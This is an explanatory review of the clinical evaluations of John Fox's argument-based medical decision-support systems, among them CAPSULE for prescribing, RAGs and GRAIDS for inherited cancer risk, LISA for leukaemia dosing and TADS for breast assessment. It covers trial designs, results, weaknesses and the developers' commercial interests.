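# Clinical trials and evaluations of John Fox's medical decision-support systems

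## What did John Fox's group build, and how did it test its systems?

John Fox (1948–2021) was a British cognitive scientist who built software to help doctors make decisions. These decision-support systems advise a clinician about a particular patient but leave the decision to the clinician. They display the reasons for and against each option, so that a doctor can read them and disagree. From the 1990s on, his group and its partners tested such systems on tasks including prescribing, inherited cancer risk, chemotherapy dosing and the assessment of suspected breast cancer. The strength of the evidence from those tests depends a good deal on how the group ran them and who stood to gain.

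### Fox's career and companies

Fox came to medicine from psychology. *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) describes his Cambridge doctorate under the psychologist Donald Broadbent, then his time at Carnegie Mellon University with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. In 1981 Fox persuaded the director of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, a charity that later merged into Cancer Research UK, to turn his programming group into a separate research unit, the Advanced Computation Laboratory. He built it up over 25 years and moved to Oxford in 2007 as a professor in the Department of Engineering Science.

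The laboratory's early work included the Oxford System of Medicine, a tool for family doctors that combined thousands of stored medical facts with a few general rules for reasoning over them. That work led to PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines as decisions, plans and actions that a computer can run. European agencies funded the first research and Cancer Research UK supported the later development, according to *In Memoriam. Safe, Sound and Profound* (Grando, Coiera and colleagues, 2021).

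Fox also co-founded the companies Expertech, InferMed and Deontics. InferMed, which the publisher Elsevier bought in 2015, sold Arezzo, a program for running PROforma guidelines. In a comment under Digital Health's *A tribute to ‘inspiring, witty and pioneering’ John Fox* (2021), the owner of a software firm that worked with Fox recalls InferMed as a joint venture with Cancer Research UK. Deontics, a later spinout from Oxford, University College London's business arm and Cancer Research UK, also sells PROforma tools.

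Fox and his employer, the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, both had a commercial interest in the technology, and the papers disclose this unevenly. *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (Walton, Gierl and colleagues, 1997), which reports the prescribing trial, states that the Fund was developing the technology commercially. In 2020 Fox declared that he was the founder and a director of Deontics. A 2013 theoretical paper of his declares no commercial relationships, although it lists Deontics Research among its affiliations. *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 2000), which reports the inherited-risk study, states that one author had worked as a paid consultant for the publisher of the rival program in the comparison, and that Emery did so after the study ended. These interests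 do not make any result wrong, but people who built the tools helped to evaluate them, and Fox is an author of the trials of prescribing, inherited risk and breast assessment.

### How a PROforma decision works

A PROforma guideline is a network of tasks. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, distinguish four kinds: enquiries to obtain data, decisions between options, actions for someone to carry out, and plans that group other tasks together. A program called an engine runs the network. It tracks which tasks the clinic has completed and holds back any task that depends on an unfinished one, so a treatment decision waits for the test result.

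Fox's own theory applies to the decision, which *Delivering clinical decision support services* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2010) divides into five steps.

1. **Set a goal.** Something in the patient's data calls for a decision, such as pain that needs treatment.
2. **Generate the options.** In practice the engine retrieves a list that the guideline's author has stored. It does not think up new treatments.
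3. **Build the arguments.** The author has attached possible arguments to each option, each with a condition. The engine checks every condition against the patient's data. Where the condition holds, the argument becomes a reason for or against that option, with an explanation and, if the author supplied one, a link to the evidence.
4. **Compare the options.** The engine combines the reasons into an order of preference, and revises the order as new data arrive.
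5. **Commit to one.** The author can attach a rule to each option that fixes when the engine may recommend it. In a decision-support system the clinician then accepts the recommendation or overrides it.

This way of choosing, by collecting and weighing reasons instead of computing one probability or utility, is called argumentation. The reasons can be weighed in many ways. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) describes the simplest, the "Bentham rule", which subtracts the number of reasons against an option from the number of reasons for it.

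Here is an invented example, much too simple for real use. A 68-year-old woman has a painful, swollen knee. She once had a stomach ulcer, and she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The goal is to relieve her pain, and the stored options are ibuprofen and paracetamol. Her data satisfy the conditions of four arguments.

| Option | Argument | Fact about the patient | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
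| Ibuprofen | Reduces swelling as well as pain | Her knee is swollen | +1 |
| Ibuprofen | Can make an ulcer return | She has had an ulcer | −1 |
| Ibuprofen | Raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | She takes warfarin | −1 |
| Paracetamol | Relieves pain and is gentle on the stomach | She has pain and a past ulcer | +1 |

Ibuprofen scores −1 and paracetamol +1, so the software recommends paracetamol and shows the doctor these four lines. If the record turns out to be wrong about the warfarin, one argument against ibuprofen no longer applies and its score rises to 0, still below paracetamol's.

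Counting lets minor arguments offset a serious one. Suppose the author of the same table adds two arguments for ibuprofen, that the patient prefers it and that the pharmacy has it in stock. Ibuprofen's score rises to +1, a tie, though neither fact makes a bleed any less likely. PROforma lets an author give arguments different weights, or write a rule that bars the engine from recommending ibuprofen to anyone on warfarin. But somebody has to choose the weights. Fox, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, say that authors usually start without weights and add numbers if statistical data are available.

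### Written rules and learned patterns

Most current medical AI uses machine learning, which adjusts a system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large number of past cases. Nobody writes down the system's reasons, and it may be hard to recover any. In PROforma, people write the knowledge, usually from published guidelines. The standard language did not support learning when Fox and colleagues described it in 2013.

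Fox had practical grounds for this choice. The 2010 commentary points out that probability and utility models need figures that are hard to obtain, and that clinicians and patients struggle to understand and act on advice in that form. It concedes that a statistical approach might do as well or better. The paper *Lung Cancer Assistant* describes a prototype that combined guideline rules with a probabilistic model. For example, the model could only pick the treatment with the longest expected survival, because the treatment database had no data on the other factors that doctors consider. A guideline author can include such factors as arguments even if no database records them.

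Someone must write every argument in these systems and revise it when the evidence changes. Fox and his co-authors have said that clinicians find the PROforma language natural to understand. Sutton and colleagues, who used it to build a blood-pressure guideline for pharmacists, found it adequate for the clinical reasoning but inconvenient to read and discuss. They drew their working diagrams in a general software notation instead. Rule-based systems can also draw on data. For example, RAGs, the inherited-risk tool, applied referral rules based on a statistical model of breast cancer risk. In 2020, Fox and colleagues suggested that machine learning might one day set the weights of arguments, though they had not yet tried it.

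### Simulated cases and the expert panel

Fox's group and its partners usually began with simulated cases, either written or acted, so that a doctor's mistakes could not harm a patient. For CAPSULE, the prescribing tool, Walton and colleagues built the cases from the notes of patients who had visited one health centre on a single morning. The written cases for RAGs were based on the types of referral that a genetics clinic had received. In a separate study of the same tool, *Computer support for recording and interpreting family histories*, Emery, Walton and colleagues had an actor play a woman worried about cancer in her family, and filmed the consultations.

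An expert panel then decided the right answers. CAPSULE's panel of two family doctors, two clinical pharmacologists and a pharmacist agreed on a ranked list of treatments for each case. For the breast assessment tool, Patkar, Hurt and colleagues brought together four consultants, one each from surgery, radiology, pathology and genetics (*Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, 2006).

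Walton and colleagues gave CAPSULE 800 facts, with which it reproduced the panel's decisions exactly. Patkar and colleagues did the same with 125 arguments and facts for their 15 cases. The tool and the answer key therefore agreed before any clinician took part, and a clinician who accepted every recommendation would have earned full marks. Such a trial measures how far clinicians stray from the panel when they work alone, and how readily they take good advice when it is on the screen. It does not test whether the panel was right, or how the software would cope with a patient its builders had not foreseen.

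### How a balanced-block crossover works

The trials of CAPSULE, RAGs and the breast assessment tool all used a balanced-block crossover design. Each clinician works on some cases with the tool and others without it, and the order is varied to cancel out the effects of learning. Because the design compares each clinician's results with and without the tool, differences in skill between clinicians matter much less, and a few dozen participants can be enough.

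An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Doctors work with and without the tool on two case sets, A and B, each scored out of 12. A doctor working without the tool on set A scores 5. Set B is easier and adds 2 points, and practice adds 1 point in whichever session comes second. The tool's true effect is 3 points. Four equal groups of doctors each follow one of the four possible orderings of methods and case sets.

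| Group | First session | Second session | Score without tool | Score with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, without | Set B, with | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | Set A, with | Set B, without | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Set B, without | Set A, with | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | Set B, with | Set A, without | 6 | 10 |

If every doctor had followed the first route, the tool would seem to add 6 points, twice its real effect, because the gains from practice and easier cases would be counted as the tool's. In the second group, it seems to add nothing. Across all four groups, the average score is 6.5 without the tool and 9.5 with it. The difference of 3 points matches the tool's real effect because doctors used each method first as often as second, and equally often on each set of cases.

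The RAGs study compared three methods on three case sets. The methods can come in six orders, and so can the case sets, which makes 36 combinations. Emery and colleagues calculated that 25 doctors would be enough to detect the difference they were looking for, but they included 36, one for each combination.

Balancing the order removes a practice effect only if the effect is the same in both orders. Suppose the doctors who use the tool first remember some of its advice, and so score one point higher when they later work alone. The average score without the tool then rises to 7 and the measured benefit shrinks to 2.5, which slightly understates how much the tool helps.

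### What such a trial can show

A well-run crossover on simulated cases can show that a tool changes clinicians' decisions under test conditions, and by how much, but the results may not carry over to a busy clinic. The organisers provided a laptop, some training and the patient's details ready for use. CAPSULE's advice depended partly on the patient's preferences and how well a drug had worked before, and Walton and colleagues note that family doctors' computer systems recorded neither. In real use somebody would have to type in this information, and Walton and colleagues doubt that busy doctors would put up with re-entering data.

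Some of the bias works against the tool. In the breast assessment trial, the unaided clinicians also saw the patient's data laid out on screen, and the program made them take every decision in turn, which an ordinary clinic does not. Patkar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which performance on simulated cases predicted performance with real patients. That research gives some support to the findings about decisions, but it does not show whether clinicians would use the software in a busy clinic. They call their results "indicative rather than definitive" until a full randomised trial is done. Emery and colleagues say their findings cannot predict the effect on actual referrals. Only a large randomised trial could measure that effect, because each family doctor makes few referrals of this kind.

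A trial can measure what clinicians did, such as whether they followed the guideline, chose the recommended drug or ordered the right scan (a process measure), or what happened to the patient, such as survival or anxiety (a patient outcome). Fox, Patkar and colleagues describe trials of both kinds in *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (2006). The trial of LISA, which advises on drug doses for children with leukaemia, counted departures from the treatment protocol. A trial of Retrogram, an HIV treatment adviser that InferMed developed for the drug company Roche, measured viral load, the amount of virus in the patient's blood.

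Process measures are quicker to collect than health outcomes, and they are the only option with simulated cases, which have no real patients to follow. Their value depends on how closely following the guideline is linked to patients' health. A rise in the correct use of a treatment is a fair sign of benefit if good evidence shows that the treatment saves lives, but if the guideline rests mainly on expert agreement, the rise shows only that doctors have come to agree with the experts. Patkar and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having their panel separate minor departures from those that could harm a patient, though this still relied on the panel's judgement of harm.

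## Did CAPSULE and RAGs improve family doctors' decisions?

Both tools brought family doctors' decisions on simulated cases closer to those of the expert panels. The gain was modest for CAPSULE, which advised on everyday prescribing, and large for RAGs, which dealt with inherited cancer risk, a subject most of the doctors found hard. GRAIDS, a later randomised trial, came closest to testing RAGs on real patients, but it used different software and its results were more mixed.

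### CAPSULE and the cheaper drug

Walton and colleagues invited 50 randomly chosen family doctors from one part of Oxfordshire, and 42 took part. Each prescribed for 36 simulated cases, 12 at each of three levels of support. At the control level, the computer showed an alphabetical list of drugs. Limited support replaced this with a short list of drugs that CAPSULE suggested for the patient. Full support added an explanation of each suggestion, which the doctor could choose to open.

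The researchers counted how often a doctor passed over a cheaper drug that would have worked equally well. They also scored every prescription from 0 to 8 for how closely it matched the panel's recommendations.

| Result | Control | Limited support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Same prescription as the experts | 25% | 42% | 42% |
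| Median score (0 to 8) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

In a set of 12 cases, that means a doctor would match the experts five times instead of three, and miss the cheaper drug about four times instead of six. The score changed less because the doctors already scored 6 out of 8 without advice, so most of their choices were probably reasonable. Much of the benefit was a lower drugs bill, which is worth having, but patients gain nothing extra from a cheaper drug that works equally well.

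Even with the preferred drugs on the screen, the doctors chose differently from the panel more than half the time. These were common complaints, and experienced doctors have prescribing habits for them that a short list may not change. Still, 24 of the 41 doctors who gave their views said they would be likely to use the system in practice.

Fox and colleagues also credit CAPSULE with faster decisions, but the comparison was with a doctor looking through an alphabetical list on the same computer. A doctor who prescribes the same antibiotic every week doesn't need to look it up, so CAPSULE would save them less time.

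### An uneven allocation of cases

The crossover design should have used each of the three case sets equally often at each level of support. Under full support, the sets instead appeared in a ratio of 4:1:1, so 28 of the 42 doctors worked on the same set and seven worked on each of the others.

The imbalance matters only if the sets differed in difficulty. Each doctor worked through every set once, so only 14 doctors can have met the overused set at one of the other two levels. It therefore supplied two-thirds of the cases under full support and, on average, one-sixth of the cases at each of the other levels. If doctors scored higher on that set than on the other two, about half of the difference would appear as a benefit of full support. The difference would have to be about 1.4 points to explain the whole rise from 6.0 to 6.7, which is a lot given that doctors averaged 6 out of 8 unaided.

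The score also rose by just as much with limited support, where the same set cannot have dominated. So the fault does not seriously threaten the finding that a list of preferred drugs improved prescribing.

The overuse of one set casts more doubt on the comparison between limited and full support, where the scores differ by only 0.1. If that set was slightly harder than the others, it could have hidden a small benefit from the explanations.

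### Explanations that few doctors opened

The explanations added no measured benefit. Of the 42 doctors, 17 never opened any, so for them full support was in practice the same as limited support. Only five of 41 said the explanations were helpful.

This is awkward for Fox's approach, because showing reasons is supposed to be one of its main advantages over giving only a probability. CAPSULE used its arguments to choose the drugs on the list, and the doctors improved by reading the list. The trial cannot show whether another method of ranking drugs would have helped them as much, because every version of the advice came from the same arguments.

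The doctors were also working through written cases, so they didn't have to justify a prescription to a patient, and family doctors seldom need instruction in prescribing for common conditions. The doctors in the first study of RAGs were in a different position.

### RAGs with a patient in the room

RAGs (Risk Assessment in Genetics) draws a family's history of cancer as a pedigree, a family tree in standard symbols that records who had which disease and at what age. It then puts the patient in a risk category and suggests what to do. Emery and colleagues tried it in 1998 with 15 Oxfordshire family doctors, picked to cover a range of ages, computer skills and interest in genetics. Each doctor used the program in two filmed consultations with an actor and then watched the film with an interviewer.

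One of the invented patients, Pam, was 30. Her mother had had cancer in both breasts, her aunt had died of ovarian cancer and her grandmother of breast cancer. The other, Sheila, was 42 and had read a magazine article about breast cancer genes. Her mother, grandmother and great-aunt had all had breast cancer, but mostly late in life. RAGs rated Pam as high risk and Sheila as low.

Most of the doctors found the program easy to use, but they had trouble when the result appeared. They disliked turning away from the patient to type, so they shared the screen with her, which worked well while they built the family tree together. But the doctors tended to stop thinking about what the data meant while they were entering it. The report then came up quickly, with the risk highlighted, and doctor and patient read it at the same moment. "Suddenly you get 'High risk' coming up on the screen," one doctor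 said. Doctors commonly felt panic and wanted to turn the screen away so that they could break the news gently.

Some doctors had already warned Sheila that her risk was raised. The computer's low-risk result then contradicted them in front of her, which made it harder to reassure her.

To get round this, some doctors suggested that a practice nurse could enter the family history, or that the doctor could spread the work over two appointments and invite the patient back for the result. Either way, the doctor would read the report first. Others thought of booking a double appointment, since the consultations took between 10 and 25 minutes.

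The explanations did matter in RAGs. Doctors who found them used them to regain control of the conversation and reassure the patient, but the report was so poorly laid out that doctors often could not find them. In CAPSULE a doctor only had to choose a drug, whereas with RAGs the doctor had to tell a worried woman why she did or did not need a specialist. The two studies suggest that explanations are more useful for justifying a decision to a patient than for making one, though no trial compared the two uses directly.

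Emery, who had helped to build RAGs, ran the interviews himself and analysed them with Walton, so the praise for the program is somewhat less believable than the criticisms. The team changed the software in response to the criticisms.

### RAGs against Cyrillic and paper

Emery and colleagues next tested whether RAGs improved decisions. They had 36 Buckinghamshire family doctors each work through 18 written cases, six with RAGs, six with pen and paper, and six with Cyrillic, an established program that draws pedigrees for clinical geneticists. The doctors had to classify each woman as low risk, to stay with the family doctor; moderate risk, to go to a breast unit; or high risk, to go to a genetics clinic.

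| Median result | Pen and paper | Cyrillic | RAGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Accurate pedigrees out of 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Seconds per case | 124 | 203 | 178 |

With three groups to choose from, guessing would give two correct answers in six on average. Unaided doctors got three right, and doctors using RAGs got twice as many. RAGs took 51 seconds longer per case than paper (this is the median of the differences, so it does not equal the gap in the table). The confidence interval for the gain over paper was 2.5 to 3.5 correct decisions, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

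Pen and paper was a weak but realistic comparison. The doctors could consult any printed referral guidelines they had, and every practice in the county had received some by post in 1997, but only three of the 36 doctors had them in the room.

RAGs and Cyrillic both relied on the Claus model, which was derived from a study of 4,730 cases and estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her relatives' cancers. Cyrillic gave the doctor the resulting percentages, while RAGs recommended where to send the patient.

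Sheila's case shows why a percentage may not be enough to decide on a referral. Cyrillic estimated her chance of carrying a faulty BRCA gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, at 7%. It estimated her lifetime risk of breast cancer at 13%, compared with 9% for women in general. Whether her doctor should refer her depends on the guideline's thresholds, and a doctor who doesn't remember them gains little from knowing her risk. Emery and colleagues found that the numbers helped only when they were extreme.

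RAGs also had a simpler screen than Cyrillic, made mistakes easier to correct and prompted the doctor for the minimum data needed for a risk assessment. It labelled each relative, which was useful because some of the doctors were unsure what a cousin or a great-aunt was. The study cannot separate these advantages from the effect of the advice. One good reason to think the advice mattered most is that Cyrillic clearly improved the pedigrees compared with paper but hardly improved decisions.

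Coulson, Glasspool and colleagues (2001) argue in *RAGs* that people understand reasons for and against a raised risk more easily than numerical probabilities. The study offers less support for this claim, which may well be true, because the doctors who saw the reasons also saw the recommendation and could get full marks by following it. When asked what an ideal program would provide, they ranked referral advice first, drawing family trees second, and explanations and evidence third.

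The doctors rarely ignored RAGs' advice, and most of the remaining errors came from entering the family history wrongly. With CAPSULE, by contrast, doctors often prescribed something else even when the system had shown them the answer. Much of the difference is probably because doctors defer more readily on subjects they know they don't understand well.

RAGs also makes the decision depend less on the doctor's judgement and more on the accuracy of the data. The written cases supplied a complete and correct family history, whereas real patients misremember which relative had which cancer. The 51-second figure is also too low for real consultations, because it leaves out the conversation with the patient. Thirty-three of the 36 doctors preferred RAGs overall, but they had not yet tried to fit it into a morning's appointments.

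### GRAIDS and real referrals

GRAIDS (Genetic Risk Assessment on the Internet with Decision Support) brought this kind of software into ordinary practice. *The GRAIDS Trial* (Emery, Morris and colleagues, 2007) reports a cluster randomised trial in 45 practices in the east of England. This type of trial randomises whole practices instead of single patients.

Fox's group had at most an indirect part in the GRAIDS trial. None of the seven authors came from his laboratory. The software drew its pedigrees with technology from Cyrillic, the program that RAGs had outperformed, and the description of how it assessed risk does not mention PROforma. The connection to RAGs was through Emery and the lessons of the earlier work. According to the trial report, the RAGs studies "underpinned the development" of GRAIDS, and an earlier article with the same short title, *The GRAIDS Trial* (Emery, 2005),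 presents the two together. The trial is therefore evidence about the idea behind RAGs, that a family doctor does better with a pedigree tool linked to referral advice, but not about PROforma or argumentation.

In the 23 GRAIDS practices, each team chose a lead clinician, or sometimes two, to see every patient worried about a family history of breast or bowel cancer. The lead clinicians had 90 minutes of training with the software. Patients filled in a family history questionnaire before they came. The 22 comparison practices had the same 45-minute talk on cancer genetics as the GRAIDS practices and then received the regional guidelines by post.

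GRAIDS practices referred 6.2 patients a year to the regional genetics clinic for every 10,000 on their lists, against 3.2 in the comparison practices. Their referrals also followed the guidelines more often. The family history in the letter met the criteria in 174 of 183 assessments, against 67 of 85 in the comparison practices, an odds ratio of 5.2 (confidence interval 1.7 to 15.8).

That measure is limited because the researchers judged the letters by the same regional guidelines that the software applied. The genetics clinic provided a more independent check, since its staff made their own assessment of each patient who attended.

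| Referrals the clinic judged to be at increased risk | GRAIDS practices | Comparison practices |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 60 of 78 (77%) | 23 of 33 (70%) |
| Bowel cancer | 30 of 54 (56%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Both together | 90 of 132 (68%) | 40 of 53 (75%) |

By this standard GRAIDS referrals were no better overall, and for bowel cancer they were worse. Emery and colleagues attribute the bowel cancer result to the guideline, which was broad enough to include people at moderate risk. Doctors who half remember a broad guideline may correct for it with common sense, while software applies it to everyone. The RAGs evaluation had avoided this problem because the answers counted as correct for its simulated cases were close to RAGs' own rules.

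The published article reports all this. The charity Cancer Research UK helped fund the trial, and its announcement, *New computer software helps GPs spot family cancer risk* (2007), gives the guideline figures but leaves out the clinic's assessments.

The rise in referrals was also the opposite of what the RAGs work had led people to expect. Emery and colleagues had hoped in 2000 that the software would help family doctors reassure low-risk women and spare the clinics needless visits. In GRAIDS, the clinic's assessments found 50 more cases of increased risk than in the comparison practices, but also 29 more at ordinary risk, 21 of them for bowel cancer. Whether the extra referrals were worthwhile depends on how much the 50 people at increased risk gained from screening or preventive treatment, which the trial did not measure. The original plan, publicly registered in ISRCTN's *Cluster randomised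 controlled trial of computer decision support* (2002), included the cost of each appropriate referral, but the 2007 results do not give that figure.

GRAIDS clinicians did not refer 78 of the 219 patients they assessed with the software to the genetics clinic. Encouragingly, these patients rated their own risk lower than referred patients rated theirs. But the researchers had no record of the patients whom comparison practices saw and did not refer, so it is not known whether GRAIDS reassured more people than usual care did.

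Patients referred by GRAIDS practices were less worried about cancer than those referred by comparison practices, with average scores of 5.7 and 7.2 respectively. This could be because they had a longer talk with a prepared clinician, or because GRAIDS led practices to refer people who were calmer to begin with and would otherwise not have been referred. Worry was not measured before the consultation, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

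It is unclear how much the software contributed to these results, because the trial tested a whole service. Practices got the program along with a trained clinician, a questionnaire and appointments that lasted a median of 28 minutes. A trained nurse with the same appointment time and a paper copy of the guidelines might have achieved much of the result. Testing this would have required a third group of practices with the lead clinician but no software.

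Use was also low, at about eight times a year for every 10,000 patients. The lead clinicians attributed this to few people asking, and nearly all of these clinicians wanted to keep the software.

Later tools have not become routine in family practice either. Miroševič, Klemenc-Ketiš and Peterlin (2022), in *Family history tools for primary care*, found 26 of them, which were underused and had little good evidence of accuracy. The leading British program is now CanRisk, from the University of Cambridge. *Evaluating clinician acceptability of the prototype CanRisk tool* (2020) describes a prototype that calculates a woman's risk and places it in a category from the national guidelines, but does not recommend what to do next. The prototype offers more than Cyrillic gave the doctors in 2000, but less than RAGs did. The *CanRisk-GP protocol* (2025) describes a study of whether general practices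 could feasibly use CanRisk.

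## Did the cancer and hospital tools prevent errors or help patients?

LISA, for leukaemia doses, and TADS, for suspected breast cancer, prevented most of clinicians' errors on simulated cases. The evidence closest to a patient outcome comes from HAVANA, an HIV trial. Fox cited it in support of Retrogram, but the trial shows less about the software than he said.

### Cancer referral in family practice

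The Early Referrals Application, which Bury, Humber and Fox described in about 2001, was meant to help family doctors pick out the few patients with coughs, tiredness or stomach pain who need an urgent cancer referral. In 2006 Fox and colleagues listed cancer referral among the uses of PROforma that had been evaluated in family practice. They reported results for CAPSULE and RAGs but not for cancer referral, so the tool adds nothing to the evidence that PROforma improves decisions.

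Other makers' referral tools have had much larger tests, with modest results. In 2013, 439 English practices tried software that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from the medical record and shows a prompt if the risk is 2% or more. Moffat, Ironmonger and Green (2014), in *Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer (CDS) Project*, report that the tool changed the doctor's decision in 19% of the uses that doctors chose to record, but they found no strong evidence of more urgent referrals. Price, Spencer and colleagues (2019), in *Availability and use of cancer decision-support tools*, surveyed British practices and found that only 38 of the 227 that replied had a doctor with access to such a tool who was likely to use it. In a randomised trial in 40 Australian practices, Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*,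 tested software that flags abnormal blood results. With the software, 76% of patients received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70% without it, but the adjusted difference was 2.6 points (confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9), which could easily be chance. A larger English trial, ERICA, should show whether such tools lead doctors to find cancers at an earlier stage. ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019) lists a target of 530 practices and planned publication in December 2025, but in October 2026 Abel (2026), in *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog, by Professor Gary Abel*, still described the Exeter group's tools as on trial. According to *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, doctors who used them in ERICA felt they had lost some freedom in talking to patients and making decisions.

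The Australian trial suggests one reason why good results on simulated cases may not carry over to real practice. Chima and colleagues, including Emery from the RAGs studies, expected doctors in the comparison practices to follow up only 30% of patients properly. They actually followed up 70% properly, so the software had far fewer lapses to correct. RAGs could double the number of correct decisions because unaided doctors got half the cases wrong. How much a tool helps depends on how often doctors make mistakes without it, and test cases can give a poor estimate of that.

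### LISA and the weekly dose

Children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia take chemotherapy for two to three years after their initial treatment. Each week a clinician adjusts the dose according to the child's blood count. Too high a dose can leave the child open to serious infection, and too low a dose may let the leukaemia return. When Fox's group built LISA, more than 95% of British children with the disease were in Medical Research Council trials, and the trial protocol set rules for the dose.

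The rules are hard to follow because the dose depends on earlier blood counts as well as the latest one. Suppose two children have the same normal count today, but one has been on the full dose for months and the other went down to half after a low count last week. The first stays on the full dose, but the second may have to stay on half until the count has been normal for longer. A hurried doctor who looked only at today's count would give both the same dose. LISA's developers wrote the rules in PROforma as a set of states, with conditions for moving between them.

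*A quantitative and qualitative evaluation of LISA, a decision support system* (Bury, Hurt and colleagues, 2004) describes a balanced-block crossover study of 36 clinicians whose experience with the disease varied widely. Each clinician chose doses for eight simulated cases, four with LISA and four with the usual paper records and guidance. They made mistakes in 54 of the 144 prescriptions written without LISA (37.5%) and in none of those written with it.

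Fox and colleagues describe this as deviations from the protocol falling from 37% to zero, but only the mistaken deviations fell to zero. Clinicians also departed from the protocol on purpose, seven times with LISA and six times without it. This is reassuring because the software removed errors without making clinicians less willing to depart from the protocol when they saw a reason to.

The result is also easier to trust than CAPSULE's in one respect, because the protocol's fixed rules determine the right dose, whereas the right prescription for a sore throat is partly a matter of opinion. Still, Fox and colleagues call the study only indicative because it used past cases. The study also could not test one of LISA's main purposes, which was to make a child's blood counts available at every hospital involved in the treatment.

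LISA helped inexperienced clinicians decide faster but slowed experts down. Even so, 35 of the 36 clinicians said they would be likely to use it. By 2006 it had been adopted in a prospective trial led by Cancer Research UK's children's cancer unit.

### Making LISA's advice safe

Software that prevents clinicians' errors can also introduce new ones. A wrong rule in LISA could affect every child whose blood count triggers it, while a doctor's slip usually affects one child. Clinicians might not notice the wrong rule, since they seldom overrode LISA's advice in the trial.

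LISA's developers set out a safety strategy in 2003, citing methods from safety engineering. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry. A team goes through each flow in a system, such as the coolant in a chemical plant, and asks what would happen if it failed in certain standard ways, for instance if there were none, too much, or it came late. In a program like LISA the flow is information, so the team would ask what happens if this week's blood count is missing, comes from another child or arrives after the dose is due. They then look for a safeguard against each danger, such as having the program refuse to suggest a dose without a recent count.

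Another method they cite is N-version programming, in which programmers independently write versions of the same part of the software and the system compares their answers. If two versions give different doses, at least one must be wrong, and the program can withhold its advice until someone investigates. This would not catch an error in the protocol itself, or a misreading of it that both programmers shared.

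The developers expected safety to become a major problem for medical AI, but thought fairly simple techniques could deal with it in LISA's case. That seems reasonable because LISA applies written dosing rules, so testers can work out the correct dose for any series of blood counts and check the program against it. This would be harder for a breast clinic, where the guidelines leave more to judgement.

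### TADS and four linked decisions

A woman with a breast symptom may go to a triple assessment clinic, where she has an examination, a scan and, if she needs one, a biopsy, all in one session. TADS (Triple Assessment Decision Support), part of Fox's CREDO programme on breast cancer care, advises on four decisions in that session:

- **Inherited risk:** low, medium or high.
- **Imaging:** a mammogram, an ultrasound scan, both or neither.
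- **Biopsy:** a fine needle, a thicker core needle or some other investigation.
- **Next step:** referral to the cancer team or a geneticist, follow-up, or discharge.

CAPSULE and LISA each dealt with a single decision, but TADS covers a series of decisions in which an early one can affect the later ones. Suppose a 37-year-old woman has breast pain and several relatives with breast cancer. If the surgeon underestimates her inherited risk, she may not get the mammogram that the guidelines call for. Without it, the surgeon may find nothing to biopsy and send her home.

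Patkar and colleagues invited 36 breast clinicians from south-east England, and 24 took part. Most were consultant surgeons, and on average they had specialised in breast cancer for nine years. Each took five simulated patients through the four decisions with TADS's advice and five without it. TADS gave its advice by marking recommended options with green ticks and the others with red crosses, and clinicians could open the reasons for each. When the advice was off, the screen only listed the options.

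| Patients affected, out of 120 | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure from the guidelines | 60 | 16 |
| Potentially critical error | 16 | 1 |
| Potentially critical error, then discharge | 10 | 1 |

The expert panel called a departure critical if it could harm the patient. Examples were not taking a biopsy of a lump because the scan looked normal, and not repeating an inconclusive biopsy. Minor departures, such as unnecessary scans or sending a low-risk woman to a geneticist, cost money but arguably do no direct harm. The last row of the table matters most for safety, because nobody else in the team is likely to notice the mistake once the patient has gone home.

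Some of the panel's distinctions are debatable. It rated leaving out an ultrasound for a breast lump as minor, but rated leaving one out after a mammogram had shown a mass as critical. It also rated underestimating inherited risk as minor, although this can lead to a critical error later in the same session. Other experts might have counted more or fewer than 16 critical errors, but they would probably still have found a large difference, because departures of all kinds fell by nearly three-quarters.

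Experienced surgeons departed from the guidelines with half their patients, which is surprisingly often. The researchers had deliberately made the cases more varied than those in an ordinary clinic, where the rate is probably lower. If so, TADS might prevent a similar share of errors in practice but far fewer per hundred patients.

TADS agreed with the panel on every case, so in each of the 16 remaining departures a clinician had chosen against the advice on the screen. The family doctors using RAGs seldom did this, but the surgeons were working in their own specialty. Only six of the 24 participants agreed beforehand that patients would benefit from this kind of support, but 16 agreed afterwards. Ten patients took 37 minutes on average, but Patkar and colleagues do not give separate times with and without the advice, so it isn't clear whether TADS would slow a clinic down.

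### Team meetings, mammograms and genetic counselling

After a patient is diagnosed with breast cancer, surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists meet to discuss her treatment. The Royal Free Hospital in London tried out MATE (Multidisciplinary team Assistant and Treatments Elector), a system built for these meetings. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* explains that an advanced system of this type can take account of all the data available on a patient, including other illnesses, and link its suggestions to the supporting evidence.

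The Royal Free study was not randomised, so it can't show that MATE improves a team's decisions. A team that volunteers to try new software may already be taking more care over guidelines, and its habits may change for other reasons during the study. The study can show whether MATE's advice fits the guidelines and whether the program picks out patients who qualify for a clinical trial. Finding more of these patients is useful, but they still have to be asked and agree to join.

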